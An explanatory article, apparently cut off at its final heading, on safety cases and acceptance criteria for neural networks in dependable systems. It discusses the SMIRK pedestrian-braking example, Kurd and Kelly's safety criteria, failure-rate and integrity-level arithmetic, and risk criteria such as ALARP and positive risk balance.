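# Safety arguments and acceptance criteria for neural networks in dependable systems

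## Learned components, safety cases and the kinds of argument

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network that engineers train beforehand and then leave fixed. Such networks can find pedestrians in camera images, steer vehicles or advise pilots. Where a mistake could injure someone, the developer has to show before release that the system is acceptably safe, but most safety standards assume that people wrote the software and can read it. An acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough, or the evidence about it good enough. In 2003 Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly proposed criteria for neural networks that tied acceptable safety to the kind of argument a developer can offer.

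### A pedestrian brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published its complete safety documentation in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. A radar tracks objects ahead and computes the time to collision. If that falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera frame to a neural network, which judges whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the frame resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules catch physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full force.

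Engineers give several everyday words narrow meanings when they discuss dependable systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the usual definitions in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour, and a fault is its cause. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Risk is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency.

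The SMIRK team found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for a "ghost", an object that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A network that reports pedestrians more readily misses fewer of them but raises more false alarms.

Harm can occur without any failure. In the simulator, SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first possible moment in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios, but two still ended in a collision. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The brake worked as specified, but the car had hardly slowed when it hit the pedestrian.

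The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which the system may operate. SMIRK's ODD is very narrow: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use. It describes how often each situation within the ODD arises, which the ODD itself does not specify. Two country roads can fall under the same ODD but have quite different profiles if hedges hide people on only one of them.

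### How a network gets its behaviour

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes how engineers develop a neural network. They collect images and label them, in this case by drawing a box around each pedestrian. They choose an architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers, and a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. A training program then adjusts the weights, the network's numerical parameters, in small steps that reduce the loss. The engineers check the results on a second set of images, change the architecture or the settings, and train again. After the last round of training, they measure the final quality on images they have held back.

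Scripts generated 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenes for SMIRK, 616 for each of eight human figures, and 100 scenes with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. The development data included three adult figures. The only child figure was in the data for independent verification, so the network was trained without any children. The system still found 99.4% of the children within 80 metres and 76% of those further away. SMIRK's code contains no description of a child, and the network learned to recognise children from pictures of adults, so the engineers could find out how well it did this only by testing it.

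Conventional safety engineering expects a closer link between requirements and implementation. Aravantinos and Diehl illustrate this with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones that are detailed enough to code from without further information. They then trace the code to the requirements, and a trace can be just a comment above a function that gives the requirement's number. If code has no trace, it may do something nobody wanted, while a requirement without one was probably never implemented.

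A network breaks this chain in two places. First, a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians" has no useful low-level requirements, because engineers who could spell out the steps would program them directly; they turn to a network when such attempts have failed. Second, training produces a table of numbers and leaves the code around it unchanged. A tool could link each weight to the training images that influenced it most, but a reviewer would learn little from the link. Aravantinos and Diehl judged in 2018 that it was impossible to interpret the role of one particular neuron, and Bloomfield and Rushby still call the inner workings of learned systems opaque in a June 2025 revision.

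*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) had already asked whether the requirement that a car stop for crossing pedestrians should be traced into the network or to the million pictures of pedestrians used to train it. Aravantinos and Diehl chose the pictures. They proposed dividing the domain into parts, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and tracing every image to a part and every part to a requirement. They would also link each version of the network to its predecessor's score, so that a reviewer can see why the engineers made each change. A conference rejected their paper, and a reviewer, whose comments are printed with it, objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. SMIRK's developers made traces of this sort, mapping each safety requirement to requirements on the data, for instance that the images cover every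 distance from 10 to 100 metres. Such a map can expose a gap in the data, but showing that the network learned the right thing from the data requires other evidence.

### The safety case

A safety case brings that evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Assurance case" is the general term, which also covers properties such as security. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, recommend safety cases for technologies when there is too little experience with them to have an established test procedure. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim and splits it into narrower claims until a document or test result can support each one directly.

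Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) are both widely used to draw such arguments. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) applied CAE to an experimental autonomous vehicle in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*. The table shows a much-reduced strand of SMIRK's safety case in the terms of both notations.

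| Content | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| The description of the ODD | Context | Other node |
| The hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements | Assumption (oval marked A) | Side-claim |
| Argue separately over missed pedestrians and ghost braking | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
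| The component misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Goal | Subclaim |
| Independent test report: 3.2% missed | Solution (circle) | Evidence |

CAE also offers five standard steps for moving from one claim to the next. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "acceptably safe" becomes a limit on missed pedestrians. Substitution replaces an object with an equivalent one, such as a real camera with a simulated one. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, calculation derives a value, and evidence incorporation attaches a result to the claim it supports.

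Neither notation makes an argument sound. The GSN standard states that using the notation does not establish the truth of what it documents; the benefit is that critics can see which claims to challenge. In the strand above, a critic would challenge the 7% limit, which Borg and colleagues justify by citing an earlier study rather than a tolerable number of injuries. AMLAS, the method they used, would not have supplied a better figure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York, divides the safety argument into parts covering a learned component's development and deployment, but Adler and Kläs point out that the method does not define "sufficiently safe". That definition has to come from a risk criterion such as ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

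### Kinds of argument

Safety cases can use process-based or product-based arguments. A process-based argument holds that a component is safe because its developers carried out prescribed activities. The main example is DO-178, the aircraft software standard, which the survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes as a collection of industrial best practice that imposes rigour on development to keep errors out. A product-based argument relies on evidence about the component itself and its behaviour. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues favour product-based arguments for autonomous systems, because a claim of compliance with a standard is worth little if nobody has validated that standard.

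Most real safety cases combine product evidence with process evidence. SMIRK's test scores are product evidence. Its process evidence includes two formal inspections, in which reviewers from several organisations checked the requirements and the data specification, and a log showing that verification was independent of development. The log is needed to support the test scores, because a miss rate of 3.2% would be weak evidence of how well the network detects new pedestrians if verification images had leaked into training.

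Evidence about a network can also be classified as black-box or white-box. Black-box evidence comes only from inputs and outputs, such as a count of the network's mistakes on a set of images. White-box evidence uses the network's structure, weights or internal activity. Most of the direct evidence about SMIRK's pedestrian detector is black-box. Borg and colleagues chose testing because they considered formal proof methods too immature for a network of that complexity.

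White-box testing shows how a neural network behaves only on the inputs tested, although it is easy to mistake for proof. Borg and colleagues describe DeepXplore, a tool that alters images until similar driving networks disagree about them. It also tries to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. The tool uses the networks' internals to choose its tests, but the set of tested images is still finite, and a network may get the next image wrong.

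An analytical argument instead applies to a whole set of inputs. For example, a solver may show that no change below a certain size to a given image can alter the network's answer. This proof covers more images than anyone could test, but only ones close to the original. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues object that nobody can list in advance all the images around which the proof would have to hold. Proving a broader property requires a precise specification, and no one has written one for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

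### Failure rates, integrity levels and confidence

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the component fails on one input drawn at random from its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt it to networks that classify images:

pfd = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the density of x under the operational profile. The formula adds up the misclassified inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. For a safety claim, I(x) should be 1 only for dangerous misclassifications.

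The pfd depends heavily on how the profile weights different inputs. In SMIRK's internal tests, the pedestrian detector on its own missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrian images, or 0.14%. But 169 of those misses were among the 778 images of partly hidden pedestrians, a miss rate of 22%. On a road where one pedestrian in ten is partly hidden, the same network would miss about 2.2% of pedestrians, some fifteen times the rate in the tests. A pfd therefore describes a component under a particular profile, and means little when quoted without it.

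It also depends on what counts as a demand. The camera delivers ten frames a second, so a single encounter with a pedestrian can produce dozens of images, and the car may still brake at the next frame if it misses the pedestrian in one. An assessor cannot calculate the chance of missing the pedestrian in successive frames by multiplying the chances for each, because the images resemble each other and a pedestrian hidden in one is probably hidden in the next. Dong and colleagues' definition, however, assumes that inputs are independent.

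Engineers use a rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or that the system calls on often. This measure suits ghost braking better than pfd does, since ghost braking can happen at any time on a drive. Multiplying pfd by the frequency of demands gives the failure rate. For example, a brake with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 that faces one demand every 100 hours fails on average once in 100,000 hours.

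IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose the level, which defines the required rigour or failure rate, according to the risk the function controls.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous use) |
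|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs interprets the per-demand column as allowing at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands for SIL 1 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's summary of the related machinery standard, has the same hourly bands for SIL 1 to 3 and no SIL 4. Cars use a separate scale, ASIL A to D, and aircraft software uses DAL E to A; both mainly set how rigorously developers must work. SMIRK's 3.2% would fall in the SIL 1 band if every image were a demand.

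These figures do not include confidence, which is the probability that an assessor assigns to a claim being true. The failure rate is a property of the component and its surroundings, whereas confidence depends on the assessor's knowledge and changes with new evidence even if the component stays the same. In image detection, "confidence" also means the score that a detector attaches to each box it draws. SMIRK counts a box as a pedestrian if its score is at least 0.448, but that score is an output of the network and does not indicate how much anyone should believe a claim about the network.

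Suppose 25 encounters were drawn at random from the operational profile and the brake worked in all of them. An assessor who started out treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely should then be about 94% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10, but only 23% confident that it is below 1 in 100. SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios do not support either conclusion, because its designers chose them to cover the ODD rather than drawing them at random from the operational profile.

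## The 2003 criteria that tied acceptable safety to the kind of argument

By 2003 companies were using neural networks in medicine, industrial process control and defence, but where a mistake could do serious harm the networks only gave advice. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003) attributed this to a lack of convincing safety arguments. Engineers had many ways to make networks more accurate. For example, they could train several networks by different methods and combine the answers, which reduced errors on a test set, but they could not work out what function each network computed. Others attached error bars to a network's outputs, but the network itself remained a black box.

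A safety case has to address particular hazards, and an accuracy score can hide them because it is an average over many inputs. SMIRK's overall miss rate, for instance, does not show how often the detector misses partly hidden pedestrians. Kurd and Kelly wanted developers to be able to look inside a network, find the behaviour that could hurt someone and show how the design removes or controls it.

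### Analysis and testing in Defence Standard 00-55

The 2003 criteria's idea of a sufficient argument came from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), which covers safety-related software in defence equipment. The ministry had released a draft in 1989, after it found defects in some operational systems. The draft required formal methods, meaning mathematical specification and proof of software. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* recounts the controversy that followed among British engineers. The 1997 version was the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case, according to *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010).

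Def Stan 00-55 divides the arguments that software meets its safety requirements into analytical arguments and arguments from testing. Kurd and Kelly put both white-box and black-box tests in the second group. *Software Reliability Techniques*, a chapter of a British defence manual, describes an analytical argument as an argument that certain faults are logically impossible. An engineer might prove that two processes can never block each other, or that every possible input has a valid response. Exhaustive testing also counts as analytical, because it tries every input. The manual points out that showing an event is impossible can be easier than showing by testing that it happens less than once in a billion hours.

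The standard called for both proof and statistical testing, but Bloomfield and Bishop report that it usually gave more weight to deterministic evidence than to statistical evidence. Developers of conventional software can provide deterministic evidence because the code fully describes the software's behaviour and anyone can analyse it. Developers of neural networks had test results but almost no analytical evidence.

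### The five goals

Kurd and Kelly drew their criteria as a GSN diagram. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical context. The developer argues for G1 through four lower goals rather than directly from evidence. The diagram marks all four as undeveloped, and the paper suggests kinds of argument for each but completes none. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2006) restated the goals with some important changes in wording.

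G2 concerns the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes. The 2003 version requires a "correct" mapping, one that agrees with the function the developers wanted. The 2006 version requires a "safe" one, in which the developers have dealt with the hazards that the mapping could cause. Both allow a network to cover only part of the desired function, provided that part is safe. Kurd and Kelly thought G2 needed white-box analysis and favoured decompositional methods, which work out a network's behaviour from its individual neurons and weights. They considered pedagogical methods insufficient for G2 because these involve varying the inputs and observing the outputs, which leaves the network a black box.

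G3 requires the network's observable behaviour to be predictable and repeatable. A network that keeps learning in service may fail this requirement, because adapting to new conditions may overwrite what it learned about old ones, and inputs it used to handle safely may begin to produce dangerous outputs. Kurd and Kelly suggested arguing that learning stays within limits that engineers derive from hazard analysis. They also mentioned allowing learning only during development, which protects the safety argument but makes the network less useful. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so it meets G3 almost automatically, at least until the developers retrain it.

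Goal G4 is for the network to tolerate faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. Kurd and Kelly treated it as optional, and the 2006 paper explains that a developer may not need it if the application guarantees sound inputs. Otherwise the network has to detect and suppress faulty inputs, or reach a safe state despite them. One suggestion was a gating network, which accepts data only from a validated region of the input space. SMIRK's second network does a similar job by checking whether a camera frame resembles the training data, but it is also a learned component, so it needs its own safety argument.

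The last goal, G5, is that the network creates no hazardous outputs, whatever the state of its inputs. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly based it on arguments similar to those for G2 and also suggested output monitors and bounds. The 2006 paper accepts that black-box approaches may be enough. Engineers can limit an output without knowing how the network produced it. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can stop a controller from opening a fuel valve beyond a fixed limit.

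### A threshold without a failure rate

Context note C3 in the diagram defines "acceptably safe". The 2003 version stated only that satisfying the criteria would determine acceptable safety, and the accompanying text related this to product-based and process-based arguments. The 2006 version states more definitely that acceptable safety depends on how the developer satisfies the criteria, and the paper gives product-based, white-box and analytical arguments as the relevant types. The acceptance criterion is therefore a judgement about the quality of an argument, and none of the goals or context notes contains a failure rate.

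Suppose one developer proves that a controller's output always stays within its limits, and another runs a controller through 100,000 randomly drawn demands without a dangerous failure. The proof does better under C3, but only the tests give a figure for the pfd. An assessor who began by treating every value of the pfd as equally likely could be about 95% confident that it is below 3 in 100,000. An engineer who has to combine the network's failure probability with those of the radar and the brakes needs such a figure, and the criteria do not provide one.

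A year earlier, Kelly had helped to describe a broader approach. *Software Safety Arguments* (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, 2002) allowed three ways of arguing that a software hazard is acceptable. The hazard may be absent, it may be sufficiently improbable, or the system may detect and handle it. For a late output, static analysis of the code could show absence, testing combined with analysis of the input distribution could support a probability, and a watchdog timer could handle the failure. In the 2003 criteria, the white-box analysis for G2 corresponds to absence, and the input checks and output limits for G4 and G5 correspond to handling, but nothing corresponds to probability.

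There were reasons to distrust the probabilistic route. Weaver and colleagues noted how hard it is to prove a failure rate for software, and Bloomfield and Bishop recall that research from around 1993 had put the practical limit of testing at about 10⁻⁴. Proving that a failure cannot occur also makes it unnecessary to estimate a rate, because the rate is then zero. According to *Software Reliability Techniques*, a little doubt about the proof always remains, since the assumptions about the environment may be wrong or the method unsound. Safety cases treat such doubt as a question of confidence, and C3 does not set a required level of confidence either.

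British defence procurement had similar trouble after Def Stan 00-55 became obsolete on 29 April 2005. Its replacement, Def Stan 00-56, set goals and left developers to show how they had met them. The paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* describes whether the evidence is sufficient as one of the subtlest questions in building a safety argument. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that several attempts to produce guidance on software had failed and that the Ministry of Defence had decided to bring back the older standard.

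### The case against process evidence

Kurd, Kelly and Austin's 2006 paper argues at more length than its predecessor that a record of good practice cannot make a network acceptable. It mainly criticises a set of certification requirements that Austin himself had proposed with Bedford and Morgan in 1996. Many of those requirements dealt with team management and coding, and the paper objects that these gave no clear reason why the network's behaviour would be any safer. A well-managed team can write correct training code and still produce a network that fails to detect people behind hedges.

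They also criticised a development process for critical networks that Rodvold published in 1999. The process required a complete specification at the start, but developers who turn to learning do not have one. It also focused too much on matters such as memory use and too little on what the network does.

The objection is sound, but the paper goes further and describes standards as working towards excluding process-based arguments. It cites Weaver and colleagues for the weakness of such arguments, but their position was milder. They distinguished direct evidence that software meets a safety goal from backing evidence that the direct evidence is trustworthy, such as records showing that the analysed version is the delivered version or that the analysts were competent. They expected a safety case normally to need both. Kurd and Kelly had themselves written in 2003 that process and product arguments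 might be closely coupled. The 2006 paper does accept process evidence when a developer can explain how the activity addresses a specific safety concern.

### Is the list of goals complete?

The 2006 paper lists the faults and failures that each of the four goals covers, to argue that the four are enough. G2 covers wrong weights, an unsuitable arrangement of neurons, neurons that activate when they should not, and missing or misplaced connections. These faults can lead to an undesired output for a valid input, or to an output that jumps abruptly as the input changes. The G3 list includes weights that learning has made worse, and growth that exhausts the memory or makes the network respond too late. G4 covers inputs outside the valid region. G5 covers any fault, seen from outside, that leads to a missing or unsafe output.

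These lists help an analyst decide where to look. They are less convincing as evidence of completeness, because G5 covers everything by definition. The entry for weights is also hard to use. A weight counts as faulty if its contribution leads to a hazardous function, so the analyst must already know that the function is hazardous. An engineer can check a constant in a program against the specification, but no specification gives the right value for a single weight in a large network.

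### Networks built from rules

Kurd, Kelly and Austin did not expect ordinary networks to meet the criteria, because these networks spread their behaviour over all their weights, which makes it hard for people to interpret. Their paper therefore proposes "hybrid" networks, which represent if-then rules in their structure. Experts write down the rules they know, and an algorithm turns these rules into neurons, connections and initial weights. Training then adjusts the network, and another algorithm converts the result back into rules that people can read.

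The accompanying lifecycle has the shape of a W because development goes down from rules to neural learning and back up to rules twice.

| Stage | What happens | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rules | Experts write an incomplete set of rules | Analysts identify hazards, examine how each rule could lead to one and add rules to prevent it |
| Dynamic learning | Training refines the rules and may add neurons that represent new ones | Between rounds of training, analysts extract the rules, correct them by hand or prepare further training data |
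| Refined rules | An algorithm extracts the new rules | Analysts determine how each rule may change safely and set limits |
| Static learning | The rules go back into a network whose structure is now fixed; training adjusts them within the limits, if necessary in service | The limits keep later learning within what the analysts approved |

This would support every goal. Analysts could check G2 by reading the rules, and the limits on static learning would support G3. The paper also proposes certifying a "partial-but-safe" function, so the network need not do everything its developers wanted.

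Kurd and Kelly later built a model called the safety-critical artificial neural network, or SCANN. It uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, so a temperature may be "high" to degree 0.7. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes how constraints derived from hazard analysis restrict what the model can learn. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies the lifecycle to a jet engine controller that adapts as the engine degrades, and tests the network on an engine model. The results show that the method can work for one control problem in simulation, but they include no evidence from engines in service.

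### Applying the criteria to a camera

The method suits engine control because the inputs are named quantities, such as temperature and fuel flow. An engineer can write rules about them, and a hazard analyst can object to those rules. The inputs of a pedestrian detector are pixels, and no expert can write even a rough first set of rules connecting individual pixels to pedestrians. Context note C2 further limits where the method applies, because it reserves neural networks for problems where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages. A hybrid network therefore needs a problem, such as engine wear, that people understand well enough to write some rules but not well enough to program conventionally.

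The 2006 paper suggests that other meaningful building blocks, such as image filters, could replace the rules without changing the lifecycle. A single filter that responds to vertical edges is easy to understand, but a network that combines thousands of filter responses would still not give the analyst a readable statement of which pedestrians it misses.

Output limits do not solve the problem either. The diagram defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or outside the target function. A steering angle can be outside a permitted range, but "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are both permitted answers, and whether one is dangerous depends on what is in front of the car. SMIRK's hand-written rules can reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian, but cannot detect a real pedestrian the network has missed. For that failure, G5 depends on the target function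 and therefore on G2.

Meeting G2 in turn requires something to compare the network with. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, had already complained that neural networks lacked "rigid" specification methods, meaning methods that leave no room for misinterpretation. They thought it tempting to believe that, given such a method, proving that a network conforms would be relatively easy. Without a specification, an analyst could extract a readable set of rules and still not know whether they were correct.

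Replacing "correctly" with "safely" eases this difficulty, because a developer can specify a few dangerous behaviours without specifying everything the network should do. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, did this for a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres. Their method aims to guarantee that the network never suggests moving into the right-hand lane when there is a vehicle on the car's right. They also found that MC/DC, a conventional white-box measure that aircraft software developers use to check that tests exercise the decisions in a program, is not meaningful here. If the neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code contains no branches, so a single test case satisfies MC/DC. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced it with formal analysis against stated safety properties.

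That comes close to what Kurd and Kelly wanted, without the rules. It works because the property refers to lanes and vehicles. The equivalent property for a camera network would be that it never misses a pedestrian. Stating that property again requires the missing specification in pixels, so verification tools for image networks check narrower properties.

### What later authors kept

In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) searched for research on networks whose errors could lead directly to harm. They narrowed 885 papers to 43 and extracted ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for addressing them. They credit Kurd and Kelly with trying to establish safety criteria and with identifying the trade-off between performance and safety, but they do not organise their catalogue by those criteria.

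Adler and colleagues also distinguish between making the network itself dependable and adding a conventional supervisory channel so that safety no longer depends on the network. G5 had combined these two options. Their survey excludes systems that rely on such a channel. In the long term, they want to establish how far particular engineering methods increase confidence in a network, so that standards can require those methods. This aim is closer to the process-based approach that the 2006 paper attacked, and the 2006 objection would still apply to any method whose effect on dangerous failures has not been demonstrated.

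The original obstacle remained. In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote that the field considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe, partly because it is difficult to show how a network reaches its conclusions.

Safety cases for perception networks still use Kurd and Kelly's structured argument but have mostly dropped the white-box requirement. Adler and colleagues describe work by Burton and others that uses GSN to argue about camera-based perception in highly automated driving. SMIRK's developers check inputs, as G4 requires, and reject some impossible outputs, as G5 requires. For the function itself, they rely on test results judged against a maximum miss rate.

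## How an acceptable level of risk is set and passed down to the component

SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians and the matching example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, an accuracy of at least 0.93 at identifying people, are not derived from a tolerable number of injuries. To derive a limit that way, someone first has to decide how much harm the whole vehicle may cause, and engineers can then work out how often the detector may fail. For the decision about the vehicle, AMLAS suggests considering the performance of an existing system, safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting.

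The acceptable level of risk cannot be zero. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that standards define safety as freedom from "unreasonable" or "unacceptable" risk, which allows some risk. Rules that treat safety as the absence of all risk could, at worst, keep automated vehicles off the road altogether.

### Four risk criteria

| Criterion | Rule | What it asks of a network that replaces a driver |
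|---|---|---|
| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Reduce the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth | Every worthwhile improvement, whatever the miss rate already is |
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") | A new system carries no more risk than an equivalent existing one | To match an existing automatic system, if there is one |
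| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | A technical system adds no significant risk to those people already face | A very low failure rate, however badly people drive |
| Positive risk balance | An automated vehicle causes less harm than human drivers | To beat a chosen human baseline |

ALARP normally applies only to risks between an upper limit, above which a risk is intolerable, and a lower limit, below which it is broadly acceptable. IGEM, the professional body for British gas engineers, draws these regions on a chart of how often an event may kill a given number of people. IGEM suggests a maximum of once in a thousand years for an event that would kill 12. Limits differ widely between countries and industries. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists 10⁻⁴ a year for large industrial plants in Britain and 10⁻⁶ for new facilities in the Netherlands.

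Between the limits, a developer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The ALARP guidance from Ireland's Commission for Energy Regulation has an appendix on the disproportion factor. In an invented example, collecting more night-time images would cost €300,000 and prevent 0.1 deaths over a fleet's lifetime, and the regulator values a prevented death at €2 million. The benefit is €200,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure. A disproportion factor of 3 raises the spending limit to €600,000, so the developer has to collect the images.

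*Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) describes GAMAB as a comparison with an equivalent existing system that performs a similar function. This suits a new railway signalling system, but developers often use a neural network because no earlier machine could do the job, so there is no equivalent system to compare it with.

Under the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle, European railway engineers conventionally start from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and let a new system add at most 10⁻⁵ a year. This limit does not depend on how well anyone has done the task before. Targets derived this way can be very hard for a learned component to meet.

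Positive risk balance takes the human driver as the predecessor. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a German government ethics commission. In 2017 the commission held that licensing automated vehicles is not justifiable unless it promises less harm than human driving. For collisions of a given severity, the criterion can take this form:

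m(automated) / n(automated) > m(human) / n(human)

Here m is the distance driven and n the number of collisions, so each side is the average distance between collisions. The result depends on which human drivers the right-hand side includes. National averages include drunk drivers, trips in snow, and old cars without emergency braking. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A vehicle that keeps to the safest roads could therefore beat the state average and still be less safe than human drivers on those roads.

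### Arguing a target and ALARP separately

In 2021 Michael Kläs, Rasmus Adler and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE proposed that a safety case for a learned component should use two risk criteria and argue each separately. One claim is that the component meets, with a stated level of confidence, a numerical target derived from positive risk balance or minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). The other is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They had noticed that existing safety cases left the risk criterion unstated or mixed several together, which made it hard to see what a piece of evidence was meant to show. For example, a developer might report neuron coverage although nobody knows how much coverage is enough.

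A component can satisfy ALARP and still be too dangerous to use. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a state-of-the-art sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200. If nobody can do better at reasonable cost, the recogniser satisfies ALARP. But in a car that encounters ten stop signs a day, it would misread one about every 20 days.

A numerical target alone has the opposite weakness, because a developer who has met it can ignore a cheap improvement. Machine learning changes quickly, so a miss rate that is hard to reach one year may be easy the next. A target based on human driving does not tighten as methods improve, whereas ALARP requires developers to adopt better methods as they become available.

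The main example is a factory robot that has to recognise whether a person is signalling that they will give way to it. The dangerous error is to detect this signal when the person has not given it. The target limits this error to one in N cases. The developer might also require that a robot that misses the target have a chance below 0.0001 of passing the test, which is a requirement on the test procedure and not a measure of an assessor's confidence in the robot.

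Each piece of evidence can support the ALARP claim, the claim that the network meets its target, or both. Care in building the network supports only the ALARP claim. For example, developers should keep searching for better training settings as long as the search brings reasonable improvements. Scores on data that they use to improve the network also support only the ALARP claim. Showing that the network meets its target requires tests on fresh, representative data. These tests don't support the ALARP claim because nobody uses them to improve the network. A good specification and monitoring in service support both claims.

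Kläs and colleagues concede that critics could attack either claim. Engineers know too little about which measures are effective to be sure that a given combination makes the risk as low as practicable, and any numerical target has little practical experience behind it. They hope operational data will help with both problems. They do not derive a target, because the derivation depends on the application.

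### From a collision rate to a missed frame

The arithmetic is simple for a single hazard, as an example with entirely invented numbers shows. Suppose that society tolerates 10⁻⁷ collisions with pedestrians per hour of driving. Critical encounters, in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, occur 10⁻³ times per hour. When the network misses the pedestrian, other defences still prevent 90% of the collisions. The permitted chance of a miss per encounter, p, follows from

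10⁻³ × p × (1 − 0.9) = 10⁻⁷, so p = 10⁻³.

The network is therefore allowed to miss one encounter in 1,000. Without the other defences, it would be allowed to miss only one in 10,000. AMLAS accepts that such redundancy can relax the requirements on the learned component. But the 90% has to hold for the encounters that the network misses, which may be unusually difficult. If fog affects both the camera and the backup sensor, and the backup catches only half of the pedestrians that the network misses, the network is allowed to miss only one encounter in 5,000.

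Engineers usually measure a detector's performance on single frames, so they need to work out how misses combine over an encounter. Suppose the camera takes three frames during an encounter, the car brakes if the network detects the pedestrian in any of them, and the network misses 10% of pedestrians per frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001, which exactly meets the limit. If the network misses the same pedestrians in every frame, the chance remains 0.1, and collisions are 100 times as frequent as society tolerates.

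Slight dependence between misses in different frames is enough to push the risk above the limit. Suppose the network never recognises one pedestrian in 100, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and misses the others independently in each frame, with an average miss rate of 10% across all pedestrians. The chance of missing a pedestrian in all three frames is then about 0.0107, more than ten times the limit. More frames would barely help, because the chance cannot fall below 0.01.

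### Published derivations

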